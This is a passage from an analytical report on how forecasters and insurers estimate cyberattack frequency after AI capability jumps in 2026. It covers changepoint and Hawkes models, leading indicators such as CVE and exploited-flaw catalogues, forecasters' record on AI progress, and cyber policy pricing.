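| September | 43 | 29 |
| October | 36 | 40 |
| 1–27 November | 42 | 57 |

With a threshold of 20, the alarm sounds at the end of September, just before the worst of the autumn 2026 surge. This is encouraging, but a good threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. A threshold of 10 would have triggered the alarm in April, and a threshold of 30 only at the end of October.

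A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If additions followed the Poisson model at the 2025 rate, a threshold of 20 would give a false alarm less than once in 200 years on average. But the monthly counts for 2025 have about twice the variance expected under that model. If flaws always joined the list in pairs, which would double the variance, the guaranteed average time between false alarms would be only about four years.

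The delay depends on the size of the rise. If the true rate rose to 40 a month, the score would grow by 15 a month and reach 20 in a month or two. At 27 a month it would take about ten months, and at 24 the alarm might not sound for years.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (2025) notes that the traditional CUSUM method for detecting a change assumes that the behaviour before and after it is fully known. This limits the method's use for cyber risk, because nobody knows the attack rate that a new AI model will bring. The paper instead estimates how events would have continued without a change, then compares that estimate with what happened.

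### Estimating the probability of a change

A CUSUM alarm is either on or off, but an insurer setting a price needs to know how likely it is that the rate has changed and what the new rate might be. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate this from the run length, the time since the last change. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them when a new count arrives:

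1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new count is, given only the data from that run.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by that figure, so that run lengths that predicted the count well gain weight.
3. Split each result in two. A small share, H, goes to the possibility that a new run starts, and the rest goes to the run continuing for another month.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
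5. Forecast the next count as a weighted average over all run lengths.

Suppose attacks have averaged 20 a month for two years, and the forecaster believes the rate changes once every 60 months on average and that a new rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Then there are 35 attacks in one month. The old rate would produce exactly 35 about 0.08% of the time, and an unknown new rate about 1% of the time. That count is about twelve times as likely under a new rate, but changes are rare, so the probability of a change is only 17%. If the next month also has 35 attacks, the probability of a change rises to 89%. The forecast goes from 20 to 23 after the first high month and to 34 after the second.

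The result depends heavily on how often the forecaster assumes the attack rate changes. If the forecaster had expected a change only once every 600 months, the probability would have been 2% after the first high month and 44% after the second. Past cyber data contain too few changes to determine this frequency, so forecasters have to estimate it using their judgement about AI progress.

In one test, Adams and MacKay applied their method to the dates of British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. These disasters became rarer after an 1887 safety law, much as large email worms did after Microsoft improved its defences. The method suits histories in which one stable period replaces another. It is less suited to steady growth, which it can only represent as a series of small breaks.

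Clustered attacks can also look like a change in the attack rate, because one flaw in a popular product can produce a month with many attacks but no lasting change. *Conjugate Bayesian Two-step Change Point Detection for Hawkes Process* (2024) addresses this by detecting changes in a model that allows for clustering. One of its tests used 208 timestamps from network traffic during the WannaCry attack. The test treated surges in timestamps as the true change points, so it mainly measured whether the method could find visible surges within one attack. It provides little evidence that the method could detect a change in how often such attacks happen.

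### Switching between regimes

A regime-switching model is useful if the process moves back and forth between a few states, or regimes. The economist James Hamilton popularized the approach in 1989 with a model of the US economy that switched between growth and recession. For cyberattacks, the regimes might be a calm one with 100 attacks a month and a busy one with 200. The forecaster estimates each regime's attack rate and the chance of moving between regimes, then uses each new count to update the probability of being in the busy one.

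Suppose calm months average 100 attacks and busy months average 200. A calm month has a 5% chance of being followed by a busy one, and a busy month has a 20% chance of being followed by a calm one. During a busy month, the forecast for the next month is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 attacks. The forecast for a year later is only about 123, close to the long-run average of 120, because the probabilities reflect past busy periods, which ended.

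Expecting the attack rate to fall back is correct if the rise is temporary but badly wrong if AI has raised the rate for good. A regime-switching model can only describe regimes that resemble those in the data used to fit it. After a lasting shift to unprecedented conditions, which is what this report means by a regime change, such a model would probably lead an insurer to expect recovery too soon.

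A single unusual day can also distort a regime-switching model, and cyber data contain many such days. *Modelling and understanding count processes through a Markov-modulated non-homogeneous Poisson process framework* (2020) fitted four regimes to about six years of ordinary insurance claims. The process spent 1,870 days in the main regime and 267 in a busier one. The fourth regime covered only one day, a public holiday that fell on a weekend. With only three regimes, that day would have raised the estimated rate of the busiest regime.

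### When one attack leads to others

In a Hawkes model, each attack temporarily raises the chance of more attacks:

λₜ = λ₀ + Σ m × e^(−δ(t − Tᵢ))

Here λ₀ is the rate of attacks that earlier attacks did not trigger, and the sum runs over all earlier attacks, at times Tᵢ. Each attack initially raises the rate by m, and this increase decays at rate δ. An attack directly triggers m / δ further attacks on average. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) cites evidence that Hawkes models describe the links between data breaches more realistically than Poisson models do.

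*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fits its model to the 2,528 attacks that the public database Hackmageddon lists for 2021. It estimates that 2.7 attacks a day occur spontaneously and that each attack directly triggers 0.61 more on average. Those attacks trigger others in turn, so the average rate is 2.7 / (1 − 0.61), or about 6.9 a day. An attack's effect on the rate of new attacks halves every 11 hours.

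Clustering makes the yearly total much less certain. With a trigger ratio of 0.61, its standard deviation is about 130, compared with 50 under a Poisson model with the same average. An insurer that ignored clustering would hold too little in reserve for a bad year.

But a high trigger ratio does not prove that attacks cause one another, because attacks also look contagious when a serious flaw becomes public and several gangs use it on the same day. Boumezoued and colleagues therefore let the publication of new flaws raise the attack rate in their model too. When they used the US National Vulnerability Database, with about 49 relevant flaws a day, the trigger ratio fell from 0.61 to 0.36, so a shared cause accounted for about 40% of the apparent contagion.

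Leaving out a shared cause can lead to much worse errors. In a simulation with a true ratio of 0.71, the model without external events gave an estimate of 1.04. At any ratio of 1 or more, attacks trigger others faster than the effect fades, and the predicted number of attacks grows without limit. An unmodelled rise in AI capability could cause the same error. An analyst might then mistake an increase in attackers' productivity for attacks becoming more contagious.

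Boumezoued and colleagues tested their model by simulating 2022 ten thousand times with parameters from 2021. The real total was 2,649 attacks, and they thought the simulated totals captured the dynamics of the data. This was an easy test because 2022 had only 5% more attacks than 2021, so repeating the 2021 count would also have predicted 2022 well. In 2019, repeating the previous year's count would have missed a 36% rise.

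### Why counts cannot give warning of rare catastrophes

All of these methods need enough events to detect a change in the attack rate. A doubling is obvious almost immediately when there are hundreds of attacks a month and the data are complete, but it can go unnoticed for a decade when there is only one event every few years.

Suppose AI raises the average frequency of destructive worms from one every eight years to one every two years. The chance of two years without a worm is then e^(−0.5 × 2), or 37%, compared with 78% at the old rate. If a forecaster starts out thinking the two rates equally likely, two years without a worm lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 32%. At the higher rate, the chance of seeing no worms falls to 5% only after six years.

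A single event does not settle whether the attack rate has risen. The chance of at least one worm in a year is 39% at the higher rate and 12% at the lower one, so a forecaster who gave the higher rate a 50% chance would raise that to about 77% after such a year. On average, it would take more than nine years of data at the new rate for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1, and AI capability would have changed many times by then. No choice of window or smoothing weight can solve this, so forecasters look for indicators that change before losses do.

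### Leading indicators

A newly discovered software flaw leads to an insurance claim only after someone discloses the flaw or finds it independently, writes an exploit, and breaks into a victim's systems. An indicator from an early stage can give warning of losses as long as the link between the stages stays the same, but AI can change that link as well as the indicator.

Disclosed flaws rose first. Each publicly disclosed flaw receives an identifier called a CVE. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Claude Mythos Preview. By October, total disclosures were up 105% on a year earlier, according to figures from the security group Cisco Talos reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

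In Boumezoued and colleagues' fitted model, 105% more disclosures would raise the attack rate by about 48%. But that assumes each flaw still attracts as many attacks as in 2021, which is unlikely. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had already used only one of them. Defenders who find flaws first and publish them with a patch raise the disclosure count while reducing the danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations were clearing backlogs and that more open-source projects were coming under scrutiny, which would raise the count even without new discoveries.

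**Catalogues of exploited flaws** are closer to real attacks. CISA added 324 flaws to its catalogue between 1 January and 27 November 2026, 45% more than in the same period of 2025. Four-fifths of the increase came from August onwards. The number that CISA marked as used in ransomware campaigns barely changed, from 29 in 2025 to 28 in 2026.

Catalogues of exploited flaws give different totals. For the first half of 2026, Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the catalogue of the security company VulnCheck, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239. KBY Technologies' monthly figures for CISA add up to 146. A catalogue can grow because its editors find more sources or confirm attacks faster. Garrity links part of the rise since 2024 to companies that began assigning many more CVEs to flaws in WordPress plugins. A catalogue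 also counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or a million websites, so attacks can become much more frequent while the catalogue hardly changes.

**Time to exploitation** is the delay between a flaw becoming public and its first known use in an attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates that the average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. Most of this decline came before the 2026 AI models. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI.

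VulnCheck's figures for 2026 give mixed evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. These figures can't be compared with Google's, because Google reports an average measured from the patch, while VulnCheck reports a median measured from publication. A surge in disclosures can also shorten the median even if attackers get no faster, because more of the flaws available to them are then new.

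**Honeypots** are decoy systems that record attacks as they happen, without relying on victims to report them. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 exploited flaws, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. Decoys can therefore reveal attacks missing from an official list, but these missed most of the exploited flaws. The count will rise if a company installs more decoys or imitates more products, and fall if attackers learn to recognise them. Noisy AI tools could also multiply attempts without a similar rise in break-ins.

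The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that attackers will use a published flaw in the next 30 days (Bissett, 2026, *EOL Risk Score vs EPSS vs CISA KEV*). FIRST, an association of security response teams, updates the scores daily. If the scores are well calibrated, their sum over all published flaws is the expected number that attackers will use in the next 30 days, which could serve as an early warning.

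*Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) gives the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores of seven security flaws, looked up in September 2026. Four that attackers had exploited on a massive scale scored above 99%. A flaw in Juniper network equipment scored only 1.7%, although CISA had already listed it as exploited. EPSS relies on attempts detected by honeypots and other sensors, so it largely misses attacks on a few chosen targets.

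EPSS is a machine-learning model trained on past exploitation, so it has the same weakness as a base rate. If AI makes a difficult type of flaw easy to exploit, EPSS scores for those flaws will be too low until enough attacks have happened to retrain the model. The data these models use can also change. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, the US National Vulnerability Database began prioritizing known exploited flaws and flaws in government or critical software in April 2026 when adding details to its records. Other flaws are still listed, but there is no scheduled date for adding their details.

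These indicators had a mixed record in 2026. Disclosures jumped about four months before October but had little connection with exploitation at the time. Garrity found that only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI had been exploited, about the same share as for all flaws, and concluded from the first half of the year that the threat had been overhyped. He also warned that evidence of exploitation often appears months later. The CISA list gave a clearer signal, but only a few weeks before the worst of the surge. One episode is not enough to tell how reliable either indicator would be next time.

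### When models trained on history do well

Forecasts from past data have often been accurate. Researchers including Ernesto Damiani of Khalifa University trained an AI model on past attack trends and had it predict a three-year period starting five years back. Its forecasts of the volume of different attack types were within 10% of what happened, according to Khalifa University's *Strategic AI predicts cyberattacks long before the strike*. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* reports that FIRST's forecast of disclosed flaws for 2025, which draws on historical records, had an average error of about 7.5%.

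These results are a good reason not to discard older data after one high month. An insurer that had cut its data window to three months whenever a quarter looked unusual would have set worse prices in most years. However, disclosures had doubled less than a year after FIRST's accurate forecast. Both tests cover years before the spring 2026 models, so they cannot show how the same methods perform after a break.

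## How do forecasters handle a future unlike the past, and how well have they done?

Soon after a break, forecasters have too few new counts for statistical methods, so they have to rely more on judgement. They can take what psychologists call the outside view and start from the base rate, or take the inside view and reason from the details of the case, such as who might attack, what tools they have and what could stop them.

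The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the terms "inside view" and "outside view". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. They base their forecasts on plans and scenarios instead, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. *Inside Outside View*, a short guide on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who expects to finish a project in five days because they can do 20% of it per day. If they have always finished just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside view estimate is 30 days.

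Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook, which its members expected to finish in about two years. Then a colleague recalled that similar teams had needed at least seven years and that many had never finished. The book took another eight years. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of this outside view, a forecast based on similar cases, was a fluke and not evidence for the method. His general argument for the method was that it gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen".

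Philip Tetlock studied the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments and called them superforecasters. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (Tetlock and Gardner) advises balancing the outside view, based on similar past cases, with the inside view, based on the details of the case at hand, because nothing is completely unique. In practice this usually means starting from a base rate and adjusting it. Good Judgment's summary, *Philip Tetlock’s 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, also advises avoiding "cloud-like" questions that are too unpredictable to reward the effort. The number of destructive worms next year may be one of those questions, but an insurer that covers them still has to price the risk.

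### An empty reference class

The base rate for worms depended heavily on the choice of reference class, and a capability jump makes that choice harder. A forecaster could group 2027 with all the years since 2009. That class has many members, but most had little in common with 2027. It will also be a year in which anyone can download an AI model able to attack a company's network from start to finish. The reference-class problem is especially awkward here because a forecaster would most like to use other years like that, and there were none before 2026.

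As a compromise, forecasters can count only the years in which attackers suddenly gained better tools. The leak of the NSA exploits in 2017 and the spread of ransomware-as-a-service in 2019 both qualify. Destructive worms followed only the leak, so the base rate for such worms is one in two. With only two cases, the 90% interval runs from about 3% to 97%.

Even this tiny class has a selection problem, because people remember the breaks that led to damage. Halstead and Righetti note that the Shadow Brokers, who leaked the NSA exploits, had given away another set of Windows hacking tools earlier in 2017. No comparable worm came of it. Adding that release lowers the rate to one in three, and there were probably other such releases that nobody remembers.

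*Inside Outside View* notes that people now use "outside view" to mean more than forecasting from a class of similar cases. A forecaster who says that AI will be like the 2017 leak might call that an outside view, but it is a single analogy. A forecast based on one case is affected by that case's peculiarities, which would tend to average out in a large class.

### Weighting two regimes

Forecasters who cannot tell whether the old rate still holds don't have to choose. They can work out a forecast for each possibility and average the two, weighted by how likely each one is. If w is the probability that a new regime has begun, the chance of at least one event in a year is

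P = (1 − w) × (1 − e^(−λ_old)) + w × (1 − e^(−λ_new))

Worms that do at least $1 billion of damage have historically appeared at a rate of 0.125 a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that this rate still holds and a 30% chance that it is now 1 a year.

1. At the old rate, the chance of at least one worm next year is 11.8%. Multiplied by 0.7, that contributes 8.2 percentage points.
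2. At the new rate, the chance is 63.2%. Multiplied by 0.3, that contributes 19.0 points.
3. The total is about 27%, compared with 12% from the base rate alone.

Most of the total comes from the regime that the forecaster considers less likely.

Averaging the rates first is an easy mistake that overstates the chance of at least one worm. With these weights, 0.125 and 1 average 0.39 a year, and a Poisson process with that rate has a 32% chance of at least one event. The average rate does give the correct expected number of worms, which is about three times what it was. The chance of two or more worms in the same year grows much faster, from 0.7% to 8.4%, and matters most to an insurer whose reserves could cover one such worm but not two.

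The table shows the chance of at least one worm next year for other weights and other new rates.

| Probability of a new regime | New rate 0.25 a year | New rate 1 a year | New rate 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 10% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 17% | 37% | 53% |
| 70% | 19% | 48% | 70% |

With a new rate of 1, every ten percentage points of weight add about five points to the forecast. Two reasonable people who put the weight at 10% and 50% would forecast 17% and 37%, and no record of past worms could show which of them is right.

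Once the new rate is high, raising it further has less effect on the chance of at least one worm, which cannot exceed 38% if the new rate has a weight of 30%. But the expected number of worms still rises sharply, from 0.39 a year with a new rate of 1 to 0.99 with a new rate of 3.

A forecaster could also add a regime in which AI has helped defenders more than attackers. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the old rate to a lower rate of 0.03 a year reduces the forecast only from 27% to 25%, because the probability under the old rate was already low.

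The weight should change as evidence comes in. If it starts at 30%, a year without a worm would lower it to 15%, and the forecast for the following year would then be 20%. A year with at least one worm would raise the weight to 70% and make the forecast 48%.

### Where the weight comes from

The weight is easier to argue about when split into parts. For worms, it is roughly the chance that the necessary AI capability is widely available, multiplied by the chance that attackers then use it often enough to bring about the new rate. If those chances are 60% and 50%, the weight is 30%. Evidence on how quickly open-weight models catch up helps estimate the first chance, while analogies help mostly with the second. For instance, many criminals had the exploits after the 2017 leak, but only states produced destructive worms, which is a reason to put the chance of a large response well below 100%.

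Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens, can replace part of this guesswork. In a survey that ran from July 2025 to January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Respondents answered first assuming no further AI progress, then assuming that an open-weight model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Under the second assumption, the median expert gave 41%, about 3.5 times the first estimate, and the median superforecaster gave 15%, about three times the first estimate.

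The original figures must have been about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that this capability is now widely available would therefore get about 26% from the experts' numbers and 10% from the superforecasters'. The two groups roughly agreed on how much AI would multiply the risk but disagreed about the baseline risk. As a result, a superforecaster certain that the capability was widely available would give nearly the same estimate as an expert certain that it was not. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per wave, too few to settle the matter.

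A conditional forecast also doesn't show causation. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses the example of an election. A party may be more likely to win because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy if that party wins isn't evidence that its policies harm the economy. Similarly, forecasters might expect few attacks after the release of a powerful open-weight model because they think its developer would release it only after reassuring tests. An insurer can use that forecast because it needs to know only how many attacks to expect, but a government can't use it to decide whether to allow the release without such tests.

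AI may soon make conditional forecasts easier to produce. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and one could ask them about hundreds of combinations of conditions at little cost. In tests about a year earlier, though, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that, as of November 2026, AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

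### Forecasts of AI progress have been too slow

Halstead and Righetti also asked experts and superforecasters when AI would let moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. Their summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, although a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the first wave of the survey. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look conservative. When the respondents answered, models were still bad at exploiting flaws. Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave a set of flaws in the Firefox browser to Claude Opus 4.6, which produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

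The forecasts are not yet wrong, because the survey's condition concerns what a quarter of moderately skilled people can do, while expert teams with large budgets ran the tests of Mythos. Also, when Halstead and Righetti wrote, none of the model's published exploits met all their criteria for an elite exploit. One took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the user, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. Still, Halstead and Righetti found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition. Moonshot AI published a model about that capable in November 2026, more than two years before the earliest median date.

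Forecasts of AI progress in general have a longer record. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, of which 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
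|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four surprises should probably count as one, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong about all four. But the participants did not underestimate every new technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

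Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. These results are good evidence for relying on base rates in ordinary conditions, but none of the resolved questions was about how often cyberattacks happen.

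Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly early in AI careers and expecting fast progress. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the five benchmarks. They were least accurate on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to rise by 27 percentage points, but it rose by 47. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI thinks that they did not extend the existing trend, and that they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

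More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers one about METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The table adds two forecasts from Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of predictions in October.

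| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score in 2026 (median expert) | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Software time horizon at the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
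| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The median expert had not expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. While the time-horizon survey was still open, METR published a result showing nearly all the progress the experts had expected for the year.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This ranking fits the idea that people who rely on the outside view do worst when a trend speeds up. Todd's own mistake is especially relevant to regime weighting. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. These forecasts were too low because the fast trend held.

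Averaging is still useful because it avoids the largest errors. A weighted forecast will nearly always miss to some extent, since it lies between two outcomes and only one will happen. But forecasters have to adjust the weights quickly when new evidence arrives. Todd gave more weight to the fast trend by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

### Low forecasts of cyber disasters have held up

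Forecasters who expected AI to cause few disasters have so far been right. The clearest example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The question, which opened in December 2025, was whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts, with a final combined probability of 4%, and the question resolved No.

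The criteria for a Yes were fairly easy to meet. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough to establish AI's role. The question opened with alarming background, including a survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. Forecasters who used that background to estimate the chance of a disaster would have been badly wrong.

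However, the 4% is the last figure before the question closed, when hardly any time remained for an attack, so it doesn't show what the group believed in December. The question also required a government, a security firm or a similar body to link the attack to a state, so it could not have detected an increase in crime.

Two older questions on the forecasting site Metaculus resolved No, and forecasters had given both a low probability. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), the final forecast from 132 forecasters was a 0.4% chance of a major attack making important use of a language model before 2025. The final forecast on a question from dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) was about a 1% chance of an infrastructure disaster caused by AI before 2025.

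Three correct forecasts of this kind are weak evidence. Even if each event had a 20% chance of happening, and the three were independent, all three questions would resolve No about half the time. All three also closed before autumn 2026.

At least one warning based on the inside view came true that autumn. OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an August letter from technology companies warning that AI-enabled attacks would become widespread within months. Reported breaches began to climb in September. "Widespread" is too vague to score, since it would fit both a 30% rise and a ninefold one. Many earlier warnings of a cyber catastrophe came to nothing, but a forecaster who ignored the letter for that reason would have missed the largest increase in years.

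### Capability, or its effect on attacks?

There is strong evidence that forecasters underestimate AI capability. Whether they also misjudge how capability affects attacks is much less clear, because they have mostly forecast test scores or disasters, and seldom the number of ordinary breaches. Even the cyber risk question in Epoch AI's review was about a capability rating. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium. OpenAI did raise it, but a company can do that without any increase in attacks.

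Outside cybersecurity, the record on AI's effects is mixed. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated several other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones, according to an analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025 and which reached $30.4 billion.

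Revenue may be the best of these comparisons for everyday cybercrime. It grows when people start paying for a tool, even if the rest of society doesn't change, and criminals can adopt a hacking tool just as quickly. Halting a country's power supply takes much more than willing users. If this is right, forecasters should expect AI to increase the number of minor attacks early and the number of catastrophes later, if at all.

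Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose forecasters expect capability to double once in a year and each doubling to raise attack frequency by 40%. In fact capability doubles twice, but each doubling raises frequency by only 18%, so frequency rises by about 40%, as they predicted. If they then correct only their capability estimate, to two doublings a year, they will forecast a 96% rise for the next year. A good record on attack counts therefore doesn't prove that forecasters understand the mechanism, and correcting a single mistake can make their forecasts worse.

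Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts forecast the losses that cybercrime victims report to the FBI under different scenarios for AI progress. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Comparing the forecasts shows how strongly experts expect losses to depend on AI progress.

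| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These medians are surprisingly low. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and doubled by 2025, growing about 27% a year. Extending that trend gives about $87 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expected even with rapid AI progress. The experts may have had good reasons to expect less, since fast growth seldom lasts and better defences could slow it. Many of them also expected the main driver to be deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, which depends less on hacking skill. Still, they expected an enormous difference in AI capability to raise losses by only about half. Either they had good grounds to believe that other things limit cybercrime, or they showed the same caution that made forecasts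 of AI progress too low. Losses also depend on both the number of attacks and their severity, so even a correct forecast of losses would leave the number of attacks uncertain.

### Forecasts of major harm from AI

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Respondents most often chose cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the most likely causes, followed by military systems.

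Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians, a rough method, gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. That is about 3% a year until 2031 and 5% a year over the next four years, so these forecasters expect the annual risk to rise.

A base rate would have helped little with this question. No cyberattack has done $100 billion of damage, and even NotPetya did only about a tenth of that. The threshold of 50 deaths is easier to reach, since an accident in a hospital network or a transport system could meet it with far less than $100 billion of damage. The forecasts also cover every way AI might cause such an event, so an insurer cannot use 3% a year as the frequency of catastrophic cyberattacks. If the forecasters are right, it is at most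 a rough upper limit on the yearly chance that AI causes such an event through hacking.

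## What do insurers do when their loss history may no longer apply?

An insurer has to quote prices before forecasters agree on whether a new regime has begun. To price a cyber policy, it multiplies the number of claims it expects per policy per year by severity, the average cost of a claim. It then adds its expenses and a margin for profit and uncertainty.

In an invented example, an insurer expects 2% of its small-business clients to make a claim each year, at an average cost of $150,000. The second column shows what happens if claims are 50% more frequent than expected.

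| Per policy | As planned | Frequency up by half |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 2% | 3% |
| Expected claims cost | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Expenses | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Premium | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Result | $500 profit | $1,000 loss |
| Loss ratio | 60% | 90% |

The combined ratio, which is the loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums) plus expenses, rises from 90% to 120%. Above 100%, the insurer loses money on its policies. The $500 margin covers a rise in frequency of at most one-sixth.

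Claim severity can move in the opposite direction from claim frequency and hide a change in cost. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, gives figures from the insurer Chubb for companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Their claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected cost per policy therefore rose by a third.

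A cyber policy usually runs for 12 months at a fixed premium, so the insurer bears any change in claims before renewal. If the insurer in the example sells 1,000 policies a month, it has 12,000 in force, with an average of six months left. If claim frequency suddenly rose by 50%, claims would increase by $9 million before those policies expired, or 15% of a year's premiums. If the insurer took six months to recognise the change, the policies it sold at the old price during that time would add another $9 million.

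A cautious insurer could charge more before losses rise. If it saw a 30% chance that claim frequency would rise by half, its expected claims cost would be $3,450, and it would need a premium of $5,750 to keep a 60% loss ratio. That is 15% more than before, and the whole increase depends on the insurer's judgement that the chance is 30%.

### Simulating events that have not happened

One event can also hit thousands of clients at once. Three companies run more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and according to Hinton each had a significant outage in 2025. Past claims include few such events, so insurers use catastrophe models. The modeller lists hypothetical events, such as a new worm or the failure of a cloud provider, and assigns each a yearly frequency. The model calculates which clients each event would affect and how much it would cost, then simulates many thousands of years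 to find how often total losses exceed a given amount.

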